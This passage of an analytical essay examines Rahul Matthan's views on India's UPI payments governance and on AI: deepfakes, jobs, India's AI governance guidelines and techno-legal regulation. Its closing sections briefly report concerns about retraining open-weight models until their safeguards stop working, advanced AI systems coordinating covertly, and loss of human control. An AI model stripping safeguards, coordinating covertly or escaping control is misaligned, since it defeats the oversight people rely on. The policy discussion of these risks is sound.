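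This is his strongest argument, but it supports having one settlement layer and doesn't establish who should govern it. On governance, he could offer only his experience of attending two or three NPCI board meetings as an outside expert. He found the board rigorous and independent, with payment apps and private banks represented as well as state banks, but acknowledged that this was anecdotal. Rajagopalan said the board represented only the firms that the Reserve Bank and the finance ministry allow into the business.

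Control of NPCI matters because its committees decide how banks, apps and shopkeepers divide the money, as a recent dispute over fees shows. NPCI announced in September 2026 that merchants would pay 0.4% on many UPI payments above 2,000 rupees, as The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026) reports. Small purchases such as vegetables would have stayed free, but on a purchase of 5,000 rupees the shop would have paid 20. Of that, 8 rupees would have gone to the customer's bank, 6 to the payment gateway and 4 to the app. Opposition politicians called the charge a tax, and an NPCI committee postponed it until after Diwali. At the end of November it had still not taken effect. Smaller apps need the income, which is one reason the limit on market share has also stalled.

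### Infrastructure or public good

Finally, Rajagopalan objected to the word "public". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. UPI meets the first condition, she said, but fails the second, because a firm without a licence can't offer payments on it. She had hoped that shared technology would weaken the Reserve Bank and the inefficient state banks, but she thinks it has "fossilized" their position.

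Matthan replied that she was describing a problem with banking law. Digital payments are part of the payments system, so they can't admit firms that the law keeps out of it, and the Reserve Bank would never let engineers get around that law. He is surely right, and it is unfair to blame NPCI for licensing rules it didn't write. But his reply also limits what we can expect from the third way, because a protocol built on top of a closed market will probably make that market more efficient without opening it.

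He then played what he called his lawyer card, saying that India uses the term "digital public infrastructure" because its definition, unlike that of digital public goods, doesn't include both conditions. Supporters of the system haven't always kept to this distinction, though it may be accurate. The abstract of *The design of digital financial infrastructure* describes India's approach as providing such infrastructure "as a public good". Matthan said he would have loved UPI to meet the economists' definition, so by the end he and Rajagopalan disagreed mainly about what was politically possible.

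### Keeping the protocols current

Matthan's greatest worry is that the protocols will stagnate. He praised NPCI for announcing voice payments in September 2023, which would let someone with a basic phone dial a number and ask to send his wife 200 rupees. But he told Rajagopalan that the Reserve Bank, through its technology arm, has to approve changes to the core protocol, and that central banks are not good at this. If NPCI took an extra six months over a feature, the apps would have to wait. When Rajagopalan asked what would keep NPCI innovating after the founding generation had gone, he said he had no answer.

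In *The Third Way* Matthan proposes non-profit standards organisations like the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintain many of the internet's protocols. The new organisations would watch the market for good ideas and help decide what goes into the next version of a protocol. He doesn't trust this work to the government, which he thinks lacks the skill, or to companies, which answer to shareholders.

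He told Varma he wasn't completely certain about this proposal, because standards bodies have problems too. Companies try to get their patents into a standard so they can collect royalties from everyone who uses it, and he said China was promoting its firms' technology this way at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A standards body would have better technical judgement than a central bank, but it wouldn't settle Rajagopalan's question about who gets a seat.

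More recent Indian systems depend less on a single operator. The network for online commerce has no central switch, and neither do the account aggregators, which are the model for India's consent managers. Matthan expects competing firms to push for better standards in both systems.

Matthan would also like NPCI to publish UPI's code, and says he has pressed it to do so. During its G20 presidency, India said other countries could use what it had built, and open code would make that much easier. Publishing the code wouldn't let an unlicensed firm handle payments in India, but it would let outsiders inspect the system and suggest improvements. NPCI has told him that running payments for the whole country is already more than a full-time job, and that somebody would have to review every proposed change. He only partly accepts this, but admits that it is easy for him to ask because he wouldn't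 have to maintain the code.

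## Artificial intelligence: deepfakes, work and regulation

### Whether people will learn to doubt video

Rajagopalan ended her January 2024 interview with Matthan by asking about AI. She asked how a privacy lawyer thinks about deepfakes, and whether the law could do anything about them or only better technology could.

In the Mercatus Center's transcript, Matthan compares deepfakes to Photoshop. He says people once treated a photograph as perfect evidence because early cameras simply captured the light coming off whatever stood in front of them, but learned to doubt photographs after Photoshop arrived. Deepfakes have now done the same to video, so he expects people to become just as sceptical of it and forensic tools to help.

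He gives law a smaller role. A harsh penalty might deter some people from making deepfakes, but someone who could win an election with one may think it worth the risk, and someone in another country may not worry about the penalty.

Rajagopalan was less worried about deepfakes than about the reaction to them. She said that nothing is more personal than someone's face and voice, and that politicians are easy targets, so deepfakes could make them clamp down on AI as a whole. Matthan agreed that many laws were coming, but he brought up the "liar's dividend", which means that once fakes are common, a politician filmed doing something egregious can say the video is fake. Some politicians may therefore prefer to leave deepfakes unregulated.

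The liar's dividend is a problem for Matthan's own argument because it grows as people become more sceptical and doubt genuine videos too. He thinks people will eventually learn to tell genuine videos from fake ones, but they need a way to check, which scepticism alone doesn't provide.

The comparison with Photoshop also works only for fakes meant to deceive. A fake sexual image can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Matthan came close to making this point when he said that if somebody made a deepfake of him, his friends might know it was false, but he would still have to undo a lot of harm. He called it "very glib and easy" to say that the problem will pass, since victims bear the consequences until it does. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which he later helped draft, takes a more urgent tone, calling harmful deepfakes a growing menace that needs immediate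 action and saying that women bear the brunt of them.

So far there isn't much sign of the scepticism he predicted. Iqubbal (2025) writes in *Building Trust in Synthetic Media Through Responsible AI Governance* that synthetic media often look convincingly real and are harder to identify than traditional misinformation. A case about text is more worrying, because the readers were professionals whose job includes checking citations. In July 2026 India's Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals that had relied on AI-generated precedents (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). The fake precedents were attributed to the Supreme Court itself, so the tribunals could have looked them up. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

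Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave a better example of adaptation at a session Matthan moderated in February 2026. He advised families to agree on a password so that they can catch a caller who imitates a relative and asks for money (Digital Watch transcript, *Open Internet Inclusive AI Unlocking Innovation for All*, 2026). This supports Matthan's belief that people adapt, although a family with a password doesn't need to get better at spotting fakes.

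Indian law has targeted the content more than the technology. In October 2025 the IT ministry proposed rules requiring labels on synthetic content, as Tattle (2025) explains, and a final version took effect in February 2026. The courts deal with individual complaints. On 1 July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of Parliament, complained about many deepfakes, according to Nadkarni. The general clampdown Rajagopalan feared hasn't happened. Matthan was also right that law wouldn't eliminate deepfakes, and few victims are as well placed as an MP to bring a case to the High Court.

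### Electricity and work

Matthan calls AI the first general-purpose technology since electricity, meaning one that changes most of what people do. Economists usually count computers as one too. He mainly argues that people worry about the wrong things at first. He told Rajagopalan that in the early days of electricity, people feared constant light would drive them mad, whereas people now worry about the phones it powers. The fear of deepfakes may be a similar early fear.

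The larger effect he could foresee was "radical transparency of information", in which people could access and understand anything. He said he hadn't even started to think through what this would mean for daily life. That is surprising for a privacy lawyer, because AI makes it much easier to combine data, the central problem in his case against consent.

He also said that AI was sometimes useful but got things wrong more often than not, which is out of date. The best models still make up facts, but they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes his question to Rajagopalan, about what researchers will do once AI is always right, more pressing.

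Matthan's own answer was optimistic. His son, an "AI native", could equal him in many things without his 25 years of experience, so Matthan had to ask what that experience still added. He thought people would use AI to do things that had been impossible, and would find unexpected connections that a language model couldn't. Rajagopalan was even more relaxed, and said that if their bots could hold the interview and leave them only half an hour of editing, she and Matthan would have more time to garden or cook.

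Both of them have secure positions, though, and in Matthan's example a designer loses work. His son used ChatGPT and an image generator to design a football jersey when he would otherwise have hired someone. At the February 2026 session, the investor Rajan Anandan said that a person answering calls in India costs between 5 and 20 rupees a minute, while voice AI costs about 3 and could fall to about 1. Matthan's later worry about how junior lawyers will learn is hard to reconcile with his optimism in 2024. If AI does the work that juniors learn from, fewer people will gain the kind of experience he hopes will still count.

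Cheap voice AI could also help extend digital public infrastructure (DPI), as Matthan hopes. He told Law and Other Things that DPI can reach only so far into people's homes, and that AI could take it further. India has 22 official languages and, by his count, about 150 in active use, so he thinks translation would help the vast majority of people. In education, DPI could provide the platform and the content, and AI could adapt lessons for a pupil who has fallen behind.

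Some of this had begun by the time of the session. Anandan said the Indian company Sarvam had launched language models with 30 billion and 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that a service for farmers with basic phones had come out that week. But he thought voice AI would have to cost 5 or 10 paisa a minute, at most a thirtieth of the price at the time, before all 1.4 billion Indians could use it. Anandan invests in Indian AI companies, so his estimate of how far the price must fall is more convincing than his praise. Neither he nor Matthan offered evidence that pupils taught this way catch up.

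### Whether India needs an AI law

Matthan cites the late rewriting of the EU's AI Act as one example of slow regulation. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models. The example is fair, although lawmakers added those rules before they passed the Act. Engineers writing a protocol for AI in 2021 would probably not have anticipated ChatGPT either, so Matthan's argument depends on whether they could have updated it faster than lawmakers revised the Act.

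India's IT ministry published a draft report on AI governance in January 2025. The draft favoured a techno-legal approach over "command-and-control" regulation, according to Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). Matthan reviewed it on 15 January in his Mint column, *The Report on AI Regulation*. He agreed that India didn't need a special law for AI, because existing laws could deal with the new risks. He also liked the plan for companies to report AI incidents, which was meant to prevent further harm rather than to find fault.

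His first complaint was that the report relied too much on reasoning from rich countries. Those countries use AI to make already functioning societies more efficient, he wrote, so they can give up some of its benefits. He considered AI a necessity for India because it may be the only quick way to reach people left out of progress, and he thought this justified taking more risk.

A poor country may well be right to accept more risk, but the people Matthan wants to reach would also bear much of it. The labourers who lost rations when their fingerprints failed to match belonged to the group that Aadhaar's designers most wanted to help. Anyone who argues for taking more risk on behalf of such people ought to say who compensates them when a system fails, and Matthan doesn't do so in the column.

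The committee that wrote the final guidelines, which included Matthan, adapted its seven principles from those of the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee for use outside finance. One of them, "innovation over restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all other things are equal. Other things are seldom equal, so the principle offers little guidance by itself. But Matthan (2025), in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, was glad that its "pro-innovation tilt" had become the hallmark of Indian policy. He also made clear that the guidelines are recommendations that the government need not adopt.

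*India AI Governance Guidelines* matches his January column on several points. It says no separate law is needed at this stage. It calls for a national database where companies can report incidents without the threat of penalties, and supports a copyright exception that would let developers train models on published work, which Matthan had called for. Companies would make voluntary commitments, some of which regulators might later turn into requirements. A company's liability would depend on what it did, how much risk it could expect and how careful it was. The document mentions the FREE-AI committee's request for tolerance towards a financial firm's first or one-off error, but adds that the rule of law is paramount. Eleven people wrote the document, so its agreement with his column doesn't show that he was responsible for any particular passage.

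The government signalled a move away from one of the guidelines' main conclusions only seven months after the IT ministry published them. In an interview with the Press Trust of India on 11 June 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country needs a new law for AI because the world has changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni suggests the government may fold the new law into a planned overhaul of that Act.

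The guidelines' other main idea, that each sector's regulator should handle AI in its own field, has fared better. The Reserve Bank gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from the most advanced AI. It also published draft guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use, including AI systems from other companies.

### What a protocol could control

Matthan's second complaint about the draft report was that it relied too much on his own idea of building regulation into technology. "I literally wrote the book on it," he wrote, but he argued that this techno-legal approach doesn't suit every problem.

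The draft had proposed a way to find out who was to blame when AI caused harm. Everyone involved in building or using a system would get a permanent identity, and the "consent artefact" would track what they did. The artefact is a digital record of what a person has agreed to share, and India's consent-based data-sharing system depends on it. Matthan said this use of it made his skin crawl. Consent managers have no way to establish permanent identities, and their designers prevented them from seeing the data they transmit in order to protect privacy.

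Volunteers from iSPIRT, an Indian software industry think tank, answered him in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. They said people were confusing three separate systems. In the first, developers train models on datasets inside a secure "clean room", and a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any individual stops others from tracing one person's contribution. The second prevents an AI service from fetching personal data without a valid consent record. The third, which is still a proposal, would log every use of a model, recording who used which version and when, but not the prompt or the answer. People would have different identifiers for different services so that nobody could easily link them.

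The reply deals better with Matthan's worry about privacy than with his worry about blame. Suppose a hospital's AI misreads a scan. The log would show which model the hospital used and when, but not the answer the doctor saw. Even with a complete record, a court would still have to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer had been careless. The volunteers also accept that current technology may not be able to stop people using data for the wrong purpose, and suggest checking for violations afterwards.

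UPI was an easier case for Matthan's theory, because its payments share one switch and its main rule is simple arithmetic. With AI, a company can run a model on its own computers without connecting to any shared system, and no message format can establish whether a diagnosis is right. The guidelines acknowledge much of this. They say that clean-room training can make a model perform worse and has only a limited role after training, so they also call for bias audits, explanations of how systems work, and specific rules for high-risk uses. Protocols could therefore do a fair amount to control what goes into an AI model, but ordinary law would have to deal with most of its output.

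Tech Policy Press's *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* criticized the draft for not making clear what "techno-legal" meant. The term could mean building legal duties into AI systems, or just giving regulators better tools. The final guidelines adopt the first meaning, but recommend the approach only "where appropriate".

### What the critics want

In *Aligning AI with the Public Interest*, Urvashi Aneja (2026) finds that India's techno-legal approach falls noticeably short. She blames geopolitical anxiety, economic competition and corporate influence for the weak will to regulate AI in many countries, and says the dominant companies profit when people believe there is no other way forward. Her argument is a fair challenge to Matthan's comparison with electricity, in which the technology develops independently and society does most of the adapting.

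In BehanBox's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (2026), Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of the non-profit IT for Change criticise India's "market-first" and "light touch" approach. They say it has let technology companies keep building surveillance empires without safeguards. They also think that the usual focus on privacy, protection and sovereignty leaves out more fundamental questions, and that AI is a matter for public debate.

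Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) makes the most concrete criticism. Railway stations use facial recognition and police in several cities use software to predict crime, largely without sufficient legal protection. Nobody has to assess the likely effects of such a system before using it, so questions about those effects come up only afterwards.

Matthan would struggle to answer this criticism with protocols. A police force that puts up its own cameras doesn't need a consent record from anyone who walks past, and the DPDP Act lets the government exempt state bodies. A legal duty to assess such systems in advance would help, and it would fit the third way, since Matthan has always said that the law must set the principles first. But he would have to give up some of his preference for light regulation.

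### Open models and loss of control

Matthan moderated the February 2026 session, so he mostly asked questions or summarized other people's views. He asked about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. He said many Indian companies rely on these models, but fewer developers outside China were releasing them. He had also heard in "backroom chatter" that publishing very capable models was becoming dangerous, because it is getting easier to retrain a model until its safeguards stop working. He asked how to reconcile the two concerns.

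Prince replied that the leading AI companies have a commercial reason to frighten people, since strict rules would keep out competitors. He introduced this explanation as one that might not be completely right. It might explain why a company would exaggerate, but it doesn't establish whether people can strip the safeguards from a published model, and Matthan didn't press him on that. If the fear is that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, Prince would regulate the machines that synthesise it.

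Instead he said Prince "may be absolutely right", and mentioned that one of these companies had called for an "IAEA for AI", a body like the international nuclear agency, the day before. Digital Watch's summary, published with the transcript, attributes this proposal to Matthan, but he was only reporting it. He came closest to a position of his own when he then said that electricity used to kill people in the street, and that the audience was now sitting safely in a room full of wiring. But wiring codes and inspections did much to make electricity safe, so the example supports regulating AI at least as well as it supports patience.

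He was more careful about cyberattacks, declining to say whether AI would accelerate them and asking Prince for evidence. Prince predicted some frightening cases in the short term but thought people would be more secure online in ten years.

Matthan didn't raise the possibility of AI escaping human control when he discussed the technology with Rajagopalan or Law and Other Things. His column *Letter from 2035* (2025) comes closer to it, imagining people who first let AI agents schedule meetings and write emails, and then come to rely on them implicitly. According to its subheading, the role of agents should be legally and socially clear "before they begin running human lives". This is more cautious than his view of deepfakes, which he expected people to adapt to after the technology had arrived.

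On 5 November 2025, the day the ministry released the guidelines, Matthan discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in his column. He explained their view that intelligence consists of predicting the world and steering it. The guidelines list loss of control as one of six kinds of risk, and mention that advanced systems might coordinate covertly. The drafters want people to be able to review and override AI at critical points, with automatic cut-offs where it acts too fast for human review, as in high-speed trading. As a drafter, Matthan shares responsibility for these passages, but we can't infer from them how likely he thinks loss of control is.

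His usual argument also doesn't carry over easily to this risk. His historical examples are all technologies whose accidents people could learn from. Electricity, for instance, killed people a few at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would not get a second chance with a superintelligent AI.
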